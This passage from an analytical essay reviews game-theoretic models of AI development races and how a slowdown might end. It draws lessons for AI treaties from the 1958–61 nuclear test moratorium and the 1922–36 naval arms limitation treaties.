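Now suppose that the teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the second team by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − D, so that is what winning is worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s. It therefore prefers to hold back as long as:

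s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, or more simply, s ≤ D/e

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the second team to overtake, so it chooses a safety level of D/e, capped at 1. The risk of disaster is 1 minus that level.

| Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (D/e) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 88% |

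The second team never actually overtakes in any of these cases. The leader skimps on safety merely because the second team could.

For a slowdown, the first two rows describe a leader that pauses alone while its rival closes most of the gap. When the leader starts again, the risk is 80% instead of 20%. The third row describes a slowdown that preserves the lead but ends with the two sides blaming each other, for example because inspectors found a secret data centre. If the cheating also closed the gap, the last row applies.

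Fairly small changes in lead or enmity can make a resumed race dangerous enough to cancel the benefit of a slowdown. The fragile ten-year slowdown in the previous section lost its entire average benefit if the resumed race was about 1.6 times as dangerous as the original. Starting from the first row, the risk rises that much if the lead shrinks from 0.4 to 0.34, or if enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.59. Nobody knows how to convert these units into months of lead or degrees of hostility, so the figures are a reason to be careful about how a slowdown ends, not an estimate of what would happen.

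By the same formula, a treaty that expired on good terms could leave the world safer than it was before the treaty, even if researchers had learned nothing in the meantime. If several years of joint inspections reduced enmity from 0.5 to 0.4 and the lead stayed at 0.4, the leader would not need to cut safety at all. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging projects for this reason.

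They would presumably have learned something, which the model leaves out. Its teams choose how many precautions to take from a fixed list. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing also shortens that list, because researchers have less time to study systems at each level of capability, and competition pulls people and AI labour away from safety research. If so, the table understates how much a race reduces safety.

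The results depend heavily on the assumption that the first powerful AI decides the whole outcome. If second place were nearly as good as first, e would be low, and a team with even a narrow lead could be very cautious. The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. If a careless second team could cause one too, a large lead would protect much less.

### What the teams know, and how many there are

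In the table above every team knows every other team's capability. Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own, and teams that don't know even that. Their surprising finding is that ignorance is safest. For teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
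|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, can't tell when the race is close, so it can't respond by taking more risks. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close behind. In this model, having no information is never more dangerous than the other two cases. The order of those two can change, and public information can be safer than private when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking.

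The repeated game and the 2013 model concern different kinds of information. The repeated game requires each side to learn quickly whether the other is complying. In the 2013 model, the harm comes from knowing how capable the other side is. Inspectors could in principle report compliance without revealing much about capability, so the 2013 model need not count against inspections. It would be worth designing inspections this way, because anything they revealed about capability would still be known after a collapse.

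Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) dispute the 2013 finding itself in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Information about rivals has two opposing effects: states that learn they are far apart may compete less, while states that learn they are close may drastically cut safety. In their model, the first effect generally outweighs the second, so public information is less risky than private information. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. Given this disagreement, it would be unwise to reject inspections because of the 2013 result.

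More teams usually mean more danger. In the example above, going from two teams to five raises the risk in every row. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a great deal. Extra teams can then reduce the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took a big risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) similarly finds that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed and less into safety. It also finds a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off. A long slowdown could add to this problem if it gave new competitors time to catch up.

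### When better safety methods make rivals bolder

People sometimes take more risk when an activity becomes safer, just as a driver might go faster in a car with better brakes. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), shows how this response, called risk compensation, could undo safety work in a race between two states.

In each period of the model, each state can deploy a new technology, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or wait until it understands the new technology better. The most powerful version gives a state the best chance of winning but also the highest chance of a disaster that harms both sides. A state that waits long enough to master the technology completely can deploy it with no risk, provided its rival hasn't already ended the race.

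In one of their examples enmity is fairly low, at 0.3. The states' behaviour depends on the chance that deploying the most powerful available version causes a disaster:

- Below about 17%, both states always deploy it.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can afford to wait.
- Above about 20%, the leader can wait too, and if the states draw level they use a safer version.

If researchers use a slowdown to reduce this risk from 21% to 16%, each deployment of the most powerful version becomes safer. But both states go from avoiding it to using it at every stage, so the overall chance of disaster rises. Only a much larger improvement would bring the overall risk below where it started. These are the best cases, because Stafford and colleagues assume that the states always settle on the least dangerous stable pattern of behaviour.

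Safety research still helps if it goes far enough. It helps sooner between bitter enemies, because they would deploy the dangerous version anyway. The result is mainly a reason not to relax a limit a little each time researchers make a little progress. Governments would do better to keep the limit until safety methods have improved a lot, and to agree beforehand how much improvement is enough.

The same paper finds that a shrinking lead can either raise or lower the risk. If enmity is high and the state that is behind has a reasonable chance of winning with inferior technology, it will gamble. Once it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so the overall risk may fall. If enmity is only moderate, or the laggard's technology is too weak to win with, it holds back until it catches up, and then the risk rises. Armstrong's model lacks the risk-lowering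 effect, because catching up gives a team no new way to be safe. A slowdown that lets China draw level with the United States could therefore be more or less dangerous than one that preserves the gap, depending on how hostile the two states are and how likely China would be to win with inferior technology.

### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma at all

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers cheating alone to mutual restraint. That may not hold if the cheat could lose control of what it builds. In the first example, where T = 5 and R = 3, if cheating carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe in which the cheat would lose more than about 8 points, it is better off complying even if nobody would punish it. With T = 20, it would have to lose more than about 93 points, or some thirty times the yearly value of mutual restraint. Some people would say that human extinction easily meets that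 standard, but the risk will deter a government only if it believes the 15% estimate.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build a fuller model on this idea. They also put the risk from racing at 15%, and they allow an uncontrolled superintelligence to be worse for a state than losing to its rival. Four situations can then arise:

- Both states pause out of self-interest, because catastrophe would be so costly that racing isn't worth it.
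- Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Both prefer a mutual pause but will race if they expect the other to, so the outcome depends on trust.
- The leader pauses while the laggard races, hoping to overtake it.

Only the second of these includes the prisoner's dilemma. In the third, verification mostly reassures states that already want to comply. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, but they think it is growing as more people come to fear a loss of control. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also rejects the usual framing and lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom.

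*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, even a huge catastrophe doesn't deter a race, because both sides suffer the harm whoever goes first, so it doesn't affect either side's decision about whether to go first. If a rival is about to build the same system with the same precautions, a state suffers the same disaster whether or not it holds back, and waiting only loses it the prize. The result depends on whether one state's restraint lowers the total risk. It does if that state is well ahead, at least until its rival catches up, but it does much less if they are level. This is another reason to agree on a slowdown while one side still has a clear lead.

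Companies could in theory restrain themselves for commercial reasons, since a disaster would end their profits. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that risk disaster whenever they get ahead of a steadily advancing safety threshold. The firms race when the danger is low, but when it is high they can keep pace with safety even if each hides its latest models for a long time. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and keeping pace are both stable, though keeping pace lasts only if the delay before each firm sees the other's progress is short enough. This matches the repeated game's result about k. Because the delay matters, Fudenberg and Koh see value in outside evaluators who track unreleased models.

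Faster detection doesn't always help, though. In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that can stop only once and can't be sure that their rival is rational. With little trust, the firms race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing forever can both be stable. In that case, somewhat faster detection may prevent an early stop, because each firm loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Much faster detection makes stopping stable again. Governments that want a slowdown should therefore probably have both sides begin on the same day.

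All these models assume that people weigh risks and rewards fairly coolly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. Paired participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately but raised a player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Contrary to what the researchers had predicted, players in the 90% group were no more careful than those in the 60% group, and a player's general attitude to risk didn't predict unsafe choices.

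The researchers then looked for other patterns in the later choices of 338 people. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. Players whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later. Such patterns are weaker evidence than a successful prediction, and the setback in the game hit only the player who had taken the risk, not everyone. But if political leaders behave at all similarly, regular proof that the other side is complying and isn't pulling ahead may do more to sustain a slowdown than warnings about how bad a catastrophe would be.

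## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 and the burst of testing that followed

From November 1958 to the end of August 1961, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did not test a single nuclear weapon. No treaty bound them, and no inspectors checked what they were doing. The pause lasted 34 months. In the 16 months after it ended, explosions in the atmosphere released about 257 megatons of energy, compared with 152 megatons in all the years before it. (A megaton equals a million tons of TNT.)

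### An informal pause

The United States and the Soviet Union entered talks on a test ban because people around the world were alarmed by fallout, the radioactive debris from nuclear explosions, according to Time magazine. In August 1958 President Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop testing for a year from 31 October, the day the talks were to open in Geneva. *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985) notes that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to the talks but not to the suspension. (William Ogle directed tests for the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and four colleagues finished the book after his death.) The Soviets tested twice more in the first days of the talks and then stopped too.

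Eisenhower gave ten weeks' notice of the moratorium, which probably increased the number of tests in 1958. *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, from the Arms Control Association, lists 116 tests that year, up from 55 in 1957. Some of the increase would have happened anyway, but the Americans ran a last series of small tests in Nevada just before the deadline.

The talks stalled over underground tests. Monitors can detect an explosion in the atmosphere from far away, but a small underground one shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. Experts from both sides had proposed 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land and ten ships, according to the National Academies. The West also wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. By May 1961 it had reduced its demand from 20 visits a year to as few as 12, while the Soviets offered three and wanted a veto over the body in charge. Khrushchev said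 that such controls amounted to espionage. Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023) says the Soviets had another reason to resist inspection, since spies might have discovered how much they were exaggerating their arsenal.

Meanwhile, the moratorium weakened. In December 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, a NATO member that had not promised to stop testing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960 and its fourth in April 1961. The Soviet negotiator warned that more French tests might compel his country to resume its own.

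### How it ended

By the summer of 1961 each side expected the other to leave the moratorium. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to test, and a Gallup poll in July found that the public favoured resuming tests before the Soviets did by more than two to one. A panel of scientists told President Kennedy in early August that the Soviets could have tested in secret, that no evidence showed whether they had, and that the United States had no urgent technical need to resume.

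Kennedy then asked three of the scientists whether they would still resume testing if the Soviets were not cheating and would respond to American underground tests by testing in the atmosphere. John Foster, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, said yes. The panel's chairman, Wolfgang Panofsky, said no, and so did Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, who thought the Soviets could overtake the United States in that case. Kennedy decided to wait a little longer, but told the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that he was not very hopeful of waiting far into 1962.

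Khrushchev was under similar pressure. In late July he told Kennedy's disarmament adviser that his scientists wanted to test a 100-megaton bomb, and that he had cheered them up by predicting that the Americans would resume testing, which would free them to test it. The Berlin crisis was getting worse, and East Germany closed the border there in mid-August. On 30 August the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded the first bomb of the new series on 1 September.

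The Soviet Union withdrew openly, with about two days' notice. This broke its public promise not to resume testing before the West did, although the French tests gave it an excuse. The withdrawal also shows how doubts about a limit can be self-fulfilling, as they are in the repeated game. A week later, American intelligence analysts concluded in *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961) that Soviet leaders had probably expected the United States to resume soon and take the blame. The Soviet leaders were not far wrong, because the moratorium would probably have ended within a year even if Khrushchev had not resumed testing.

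On 3 September Kennedy and Macmillan offered to ban tests that produced fallout, without inspections. The Soviets tested again on the 4th and the 5th. Kennedy then ordered underground tests to resume, and the first took place on 15 September. He gave a political reason: "They had spit in our eye three times." His scientists had told him weeks earlier that there was no urgent technical need to test.

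Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned* (2011) puts much of the blame on weapons establishments that had pushed to resume testing from the start. That is fair to say of the Joint Chiefs and Livermore, less so of Bradbury, and it does not fit Britain. Moore finds in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962* that British ministers were very reluctant to resume and that neither the military nor the atomic scientists lobbied hard for it. Britain still resumed testing, in partnership with the United States.

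### The tests of 1961 and 1962

The yields below come from *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000), by the UN's scientific committee on radiation, and the numbers of tests come from the Arms Control Association.

| Year | Tests, including underground | Yield in the atmosphere (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 55 | 10 |
| 1958 | 116 | 57 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 3 | 0.07 |
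| 1961 | 71 | 87 |
| 1962 | 178 | 170 |
| 1963 | 50 | 0 |

Ogle's book reports 45 Soviet explosions in 65 days in autumn 1961, 14 of them above a megaton. The Arms Control Association now counts 59 Soviet tests that year, so American monitors apparently missed some small ones. The bomb tested on 30 October released about 50 megatons, more than all countries' tests combined in any year before 1958. Its designers got 97% of that from fusion, which produces much less fallout than fission.

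The United States carried out 96 tests in 1962, compared with 77 in 1958. The Soviets began a second series in August and carried out 79 tests over the year. Their Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya accounted for more than three quarters of that year's megatons.

### Who was ready

The Soviets had clearly prepared. The intelligence analysts thought that Moscow decided to resume testing in late July, but had been preparing the test sites for many months in case it did. Most of the experts Time consulted for *The Atom* thought such a rapid series of tests needed at least a year of preparation. Some also suspected secret underground tests, but the Arms Control Association lists no Soviet tests in 1959 or 1960. The moratorium did not forbid preparation, and even a good inspection system for explosions might not have revealed it.

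The United States was only partly ready to resume testing. Los Alamos had five devices ready by May 1961, but too few suitable holes to fire them in. Officials put off drilling and buying cable because they feared that any publicity would suggest bad faith at the Geneva talks. In mid-August the head of the weapons programme estimated that the laboratories could fire perhaps four underground shots and be reasonably sure of learning much from them. After the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, he ordered a test within two weeks, even if that meant losing useful measurements. Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, replied that the procedure "appears insane" to his senior staff. In the rush, a blade cut a cable in Nevada, and the engineers urgently needed another 10,000 feet.

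Still, the Americans tested underground within two weeks, though they needed nearly eight months to test in the atmosphere. Ogle's colleagues attribute the difference to work done during the pause. Research on detecting underground explosions and on using nuclear explosives for civil engineering had kept crews working and tunnels in use in Nevada, but no similar work had kept the Pacific test organisation together. The military task force that ran it closed on 30 June 1961, two months before the Soviets resumed testing.

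The Pacific series finally started on 25 April 1962. In June a missile carrying a nuclear warhead broke up about a minute after launch, scattering debris on Johnston Island, its launch site. In July another burned on the launch pad and contaminated it with plutonium. Kennedy urged a crash effort to finish the programme. The accidents had particular engineering causes and might have happened on a slower schedule, but they are the kind one would expect if a resumed race makes people less careful.

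The moratorium restricted tests but let designers on both sides keep working on paper, so by 1961 they had a backlog of untested ideas. Most of the American weapons tested near Christmas Island in 1962 worked very well. Ogle's colleagues add that later underground tests found faults in other weapons that the laboratories had certified without testing during the pause. They conclude that a nuclear power cannot safely give up testing. As weapons scientists, they had an interest in that conclusion, but the faults do suggest that the pause slowed the designers' learning.

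### Whether the pause saved anything

One way to judge the moratorium is to compare the testing that took place from 1959 through 1962 with what would have happened if testing had continued without a pause. The last column below gives the fission yield whose debris spread around the world. It leaves out debris that fell near the test sites, which was a large share of the total for the American tests on islands and barges in the 1950s.

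| 1959–62 | Tests | Yield in the atmosphere (megatons) | Worldwide fission debris (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 252 | 257 | 90 |
| If each year had been like the average of 1954–58 | 195 | 112 | 39 |
| If each year had been like 1958 | 464 | 227 | 82 |

Yield and worldwide fallout were each more than twice the five-year average and slightly above the 1958 level, although there were far fewer tests than in 1958. The pause therefore reduced fallout only if testing would otherwise have grown from its 1958 level by more than 4 or 5% a year.

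Neither comparison is very good. The approaching deadline inflated the 1958 figure, and the mid-1950s average is probably too low because both countries were developing missiles and wanted new warheads for them. The Soviets might also have tested their giant bombs during the Berlin crisis even without the moratorium. The moratorium most likely delayed the fallout without preventing much of it, but it could easily have prevented or added 100 megatons of testing.

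The moratorium did give people a few years of less fallout. Fallout of strontium-90, a long-lived fission product that gets into food, dropped by three quarters in the northern hemisphere between 1959 and 1960. By 1963, as debris from the new tests came down from the stratosphere, it had risen to ten times its 1960 level.

These sums leave out what the pause may have done for a lasting ban. During it, negotiators learned which tests they could verify, and scientists improved detection. If that work brought the 1963 treaty forward by one year, and testing would otherwise have continued at its 1962 rate, it prevented 170 megatons of testing, more than the excess over the five-year average. But nobody can show that the work sped up the treaty. Fear from the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962 may have mattered more, and so may the fact that both sides had just finished a great many tests.

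### The treaty of 1963

The Partial Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Burr and Montford (2003) describe it as the product of years of effort to ban all tests. In May 1963, 34 US senators proposed a resolution in favour of a partial ban, according to the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the treaty on 5 August.

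They could agree so fast because they left out underground tests, which avoided the dispute about inspectors. An explosion in the atmosphere gives off a flash, a pressure wave and radioactive debris that aircraft can collect outside the tester's borders, so each country could check on the others without their permission. Kennedy and Macmillan had offered nearly the same deal in September 1961, when the Soviets had only just begun their tests.

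The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty has lasted for more than 60 years, and the repeated game may explain why. Rivals would detect a violation within days, so a violator would have little time to benefit. The benefit would also be small, because the parties could do most of the same work underground. France and China did not sign and tested in the atmosphere after 1963, China until 1980. But all atmospheric tests after 1963 totaled about 31 megatons, less than an eighth of the total for 1961 and 1962.

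The treaty did much less to limit the development of weapons. From 1964 to 1990 the nuclear powers carried out about 52 tests a year, slightly more than in 1954–58, and about seven in ten of all nuclear tests came after 1963. Testing underground turned out to be easier than experts had expected. In September 1961 Bradbury thought that underground tests much above 100 kilotons would be somewhere between impractical and impossible. By 1974 the two superpowers needed another treaty to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons, as *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* explains. Anyone designing a limit on AI training should expect developers to be just as inventive with whatever remains legal.

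However, an informal pause does not have to end as the 1958 moratorium did. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992. As of October 2025 neither Russia nor the United States had tested again, even though the comprehensive test ban treaty of 1996 had never taken effect. By the 1990s both countries had decades of test results, and the Cold War was over. How much they wanted to test seems to have mattered at least as much as whether their promises were legally binding.

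### Staying ready to resume

To avoid a repeat of 1961, the Joint Chiefs made their support for the treaty in the Senate conditional on four safeguards. One of them, Safeguard C, committed the United States to staying ready to resume the forbidden tests promptly. The Air Force modified aircraft to drop bombs and measure the explosions, and crews rehearsed. New Zealand Press Association's *Nuclear Tests* (1964) describes plans for a dry run near Johnston Island that October, without nuclear explosives. The aim was to be able to test within two or three months of a Soviet violation.

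This readiness did not last. As a return to atmospheric testing seemed less likely, other programmes competed for the money. In 1969 officials cut the budget and accepted a slower response. By 1975 the programme had effectively ended, and President Ford deleted the word "promptly" from the safeguard. US Department of Defense records show that the Joint Chiefs nevertheless judged support for Safeguard C adequate in a report they forwarded in 1977. Readiness to resume an activity can erode just as a limit on it can, and people are less likely to notice.

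The case for staying ready to resume is that it reduces what a country can gain by cheating before its rival responds. It can also make a limit easier to accept, since generals and senators who fear being caught unprepared again have less reason to oppose it. But preparing to respond looks much like preparing to break the limit. When the Soviets resumed testing in 1961, they claimed that the Americans were about to test underground and were only waiting for a pretext. Readiness also maintains a staff whose skills are most useful if the limit ends.

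The treaty survived both the years of readiness to resume testing and the years after that readiness decayed, so readiness was apparently neither necessary nor fatal. This is weak evidence about other limits, because underground testing had already removed most of the reason to cheat. The harm in 1961 came from one side preparing in secret while the other held back for fear of being seen preparing. Declared and roughly equal readiness, like the rehearsals of 1964, seems safer. It would be harder to arrange for AI, because the stand-by equipment would be data centres full of working chips and a restart might take days instead of months. The parties would probably have to slow restarts deliberately, for example by storing some of the chips where both sides could watch them.

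## The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936 and the rearmament that followed

A battleship took three years or more to build and was hard to build in secret. That helped five countries limit their battleships for almost fifteen years, from February 1922 to the end of 1936. Meanwhile, they competed in ships that the limit did not cover, and Japan, which resented its share, eventually gave notice and left.

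### What the Washington treaty limited

After the First World War the United States was completing a large programme of capital ships (battleships and the faster, less armoured battlecruisers) begun in 1916, and Japan was planning one of its own. StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* projects from the plans of the time that by 1926 Britain would have had 51 capital ships, the United States 35 and Japan 26. Many of the older ships would have been obsolete, and the three navies would have been nearly level in modern ones, with 28, 27 and 24 respectively.

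The Washington Naval Treaty stopped this. The text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) gives these totals:

| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Under the 1922 treaty, the signatories could not start building any capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions. Capital ships built after that could weigh at most 35,000 tons and carry guns of at most 16 inches. The United States, Britain and Japan also promised not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their Pacific islands. The treaty provided for no inspectors, and each government reported the construction dates, dimensions and weight of its own new ships.

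The U.S. Naval Institute (1966) complains that the Americans scrapped 800,000 tons of finished and half-built ships "without any comparable sacrifice" by the others. The deal looks less one-sided when compared with the fleets planned for 1926, of which Japan kept 10 of 26 ships, Britain 20 of 51, and the United States 18 of 35. But a plan is easier to give up than a half-built ship. According to The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw an advantage in the deal because it would also shrink the American fleet.

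### Competition moves to cruisers

The treaty did not limit how many cruisers, destroyers or submarines a country could build. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and navies soon treated that maximum as the standard size. Designers struggled to fit everything within the limits, and France's first two cruisers of this type had almost no armour, according to Weapons and Warfare.

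Between the conference and January 1929, Japan laid down or funded 125 warships, France 119, Italy 82, Britain 74 and the United States 11, according to *The Decline and Renaissance of the Navy, 1922-1944* (Walsh, 1944). David Walsh was a senator who wanted a bigger navy, and his count treats a small submarine and a large cruiser as equal. The historian Roger Dingman, however, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, reports that Britain laid down almost twice as much tonnage in the 1920s as the American and Japanese navies combined.

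A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to limit cruisers, partly because Britain insisted on having more of them than anyone else. After the stock-market crash of 1929, governments were keener to save money. The London Naval Treaty of 1930, which NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* reproduces, extended the battleship holiday to the end of 1936 and capped the other types:

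| Tons | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Other cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

This closed most of the gap for three navies. France and Italy did not accept the new totals. In November 1931 they had 60 submarines under construction between them, compared with 15 for the other three powers, according to Hansard, the record of the British Parliament. Warships of 600 tons or less were exempt. Japan put so many weapons on its small torpedo boats that one of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in 1934. Japan also built large "light" cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, then replaced these with 8-inch guns after the limits ended.

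Some ships exceeded the treaty limits. Japan's Takao-class cruisers and Italy's Zara-class cruisers weighed more than 11,000 tons, and the Italian battleships of 1934 weighed about 40,000 tons instead of the permitted 35,000. In 1936 an explosion damaged one of the Italian cruisers, the *Gorizia*. When she put into Gibraltar for repairs, British dockyard staff could see that she was overweight, but this had no consequences. The Americans took a more legalistic approach, justifying two 36,000-ton carriers by adding an allowance for extra protection to the 33,000-ton limit.

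Most of this cheating added 10 or 15% to a ship, which is useful in a battle but unlikely to decide a war. An extra battleship would have been a much bigger advantage, but rivals would have noticed it years before it was ready. Without inspectors, the treaties therefore worked fairly well against large violations but badly against small ones.

### Japan gives notice

Many Japanese admirals thought they needed 70% of American strength to win a war in the Pacific. When Japan accepted 60% in capital ships at Washington, Vice Admiral Katō Kanji swore that war with America had begun that day. The London treaty gave Japan almost 70% in smaller warships overall, but little more than 60% in heavy cruisers. Prime Minister Hamaguchi forced the treaty through with the emperor's help. A gunman shot him a few weeks later, and he eventually died of the wound. Dingman describes how Katō's faction then drove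 the treaty's supporters out of influential posts.

By 1934 Japan had conquered Manchuria, left the League of Nations and begun to demand equality with Britain and the United States. The Washington treaty was to stay in force until at least 31 December 1936 and continue after that unless a party gave two years' notice, which would end it for everyone. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty on the earliest possible date. One press report, Papers Past's *Denounced by Japan*, describes great rejoicing when the decision became known in Tokyo.

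Japan's ambassador, Hirosi Saito, told Washington that Japan had no intention of building up its navy. His note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, says that Japan had wanted all the powers to give notice of termination together, but none had agreed. At about the same time Japan began planning the giant battleships of the Yamato class, according to *London Naval Treaties*. A telegram published by the Office of the Historian shows that an American delegate in London advised against penalising Japan for exercising a legal right.

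The notice period worked as its drafters intended. Japan kept negotiating until January 1936, when it walked out of a second London conference over naval equality, and no Japanese or American shipyard laid down a battleship before the treaty ended. Britain used the time to prepare. In 1936 its government asked Parliament for another $51.5 million for the navy, *Time* reported, and on 1 January 1937, the first day it legally could, Britain laid down two battleships. Japan laid down the *Yamato* that November. It weighed about 64,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns, and because Japan no longer had to share information about its ships, foreign navies badly underestimated it.

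Withdrawal required two years' notice, and a battleship took at least three years to build, so rivals had about five years before the first forbidden one could be ready. Parties to an AI treaty could count on much less time.

### A treaty with an escape clause

Britain, the United States and France signed a new treaty in March 1936. It limited the size of each ship but not the number or total tonnage, and it required each country to announce its building plans in advance. The text, NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, contains two provisions in case other countries did not accept its limits. Battleship guns were limited to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if any of the Washington powers had not accepted the lower figure by April 1937. If a country outside the treaty built a ship that exceeded the limits, any party could exceed them too, after explaining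 its reasons and waiting three months.

Japan refused the 14-inch limit on battleship guns, so the maximum rose. Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns for its new battleships and had to keep them, while the Americans, who had waited, switched to 16-inch guns. In 1938 Japan also refused to say whether it was building battleships above 35,000 tons, and the treaty's three parties raised their own limit to 45,000.

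The escape clause let the parties keep exchanging information and relax the limits only as far as they thought necessary. Without it, they would probably have had to choose between leaving the treaty and letting Japan outbuild them. But the clause also meant that Japan, which had not signed the treaty, was in effect setting their limits. An AI treaty with such a clause would have the same weakness if a major developer stayed outside it.

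The 1930 treaty had a milder version, which let a signatory build more if naval construction by a country outside the treaty threatened it, and let the other signatories increase in proportion. The Americans became entitled to about 76,000 extra tons when another signatory used this provision, but they had not yet used up their original allowance.

### How much the navies built

The first three columns of this table come from a British parliamentary answer in Hansard. The last column shows the maximum under the treaties and may use a slightly different measure of weight.

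| Fleet (thousand tons) | 1914 | November 1918 | January 1930 | Maximum for end of 1936 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and dominions | 2,160 | 2,566 | 1,253 | 1,151 |
| United States | 881 | 1,100 | 1,204 | 1,139 |
| Japan | 522 | 661 | 807 | 714 |
| France | 746 | 670 | 496 | not agreed |
| Italy | 354 | 380 | 311 | not agreed |

The British fleet halved after the war, while the American and Japanese fleets grew, partly because shipyards finished ships they had begun before the treaty.

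Fleet totals are a poor measure of new construction because navies were constantly scrapping old ships. Reliable figures for tonnage laid down are hard to find for small ships, but the record for capital ships is good. The tonnages below are approximate and include ships that were never finished.

| Capital ships laid down | November 1918 to February 1922 | February 1922 to 1936 | 1937 to Pearl Harbor |
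|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 (620,000 tons) | 0 | 10 (390,000 tons) |
| Japan | 6 (240,000 tons) | 0 | 4 (255,000 tons) |
| Britain | 0 | 2 (67,000 tons) | 8 (300,000 tons) |
| France | 0 | 4 (125,000 tons) | 1 (35,000 tons) |
| Italy | 0 | 2 (80,000 tons) | 2 (80,000 tons) |

The treaty stopped the race in capital ships among the three largest navies, and building resumed when it ended. But the United States and Japan, which had been racing before the treaty, built no faster after it. The Americans laid down about 190,000 tons a year before the treaty and about 80,000 a year after it. Only Britain built faster afterwards, and it had not been laying down any capital ships before the treaty.

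### Whether the Americans were making up for lost time

The US Navy's later growth looks like the release of an overhang, and surveys of other technologies sometimes count it as a partial example. Barrett (2005), in *An Analysis of the Causal Factors Behind the United States Navy's Warship-Building*, counts 586 warships that the government funded between 1933 and Pearl Harbor:

| Fiscal year | Warships funded |
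|---|---|
| 1934 | 35 |
| 1935 | 27 |
| 1936 | 23 |
| 1937 | 18 |
| 1938 | 28 |
| 1939 | 5 |
| 1940 | 20 |
| 1941, original plan | 21 |
| 1941, added in May and July 1940 | 322 |
| 1942 | 87 |

The treaty expired in the middle of fiscal year 1937. The number of ships the Americans funded rose a little the next year and then fell to five. It jumped more than three years after the treaty expired, as Germany defeated France, and about 70% of the ships were funded in that last phase. If the treaty had been holding the Americans back, the jump should have come when it expired.

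The treaty limits could not have been the main obstacle, because the Americans had never reached them. The U.S. Naval Institute (1938) calculated that by June 1939 the United States would have provided for only 69% of the tonnage it was allowed, or 73% if the extra tonnage allowed under the escape clause is excluded. Congress could have funded hundreds of thousands more tons without breaking any treaty.

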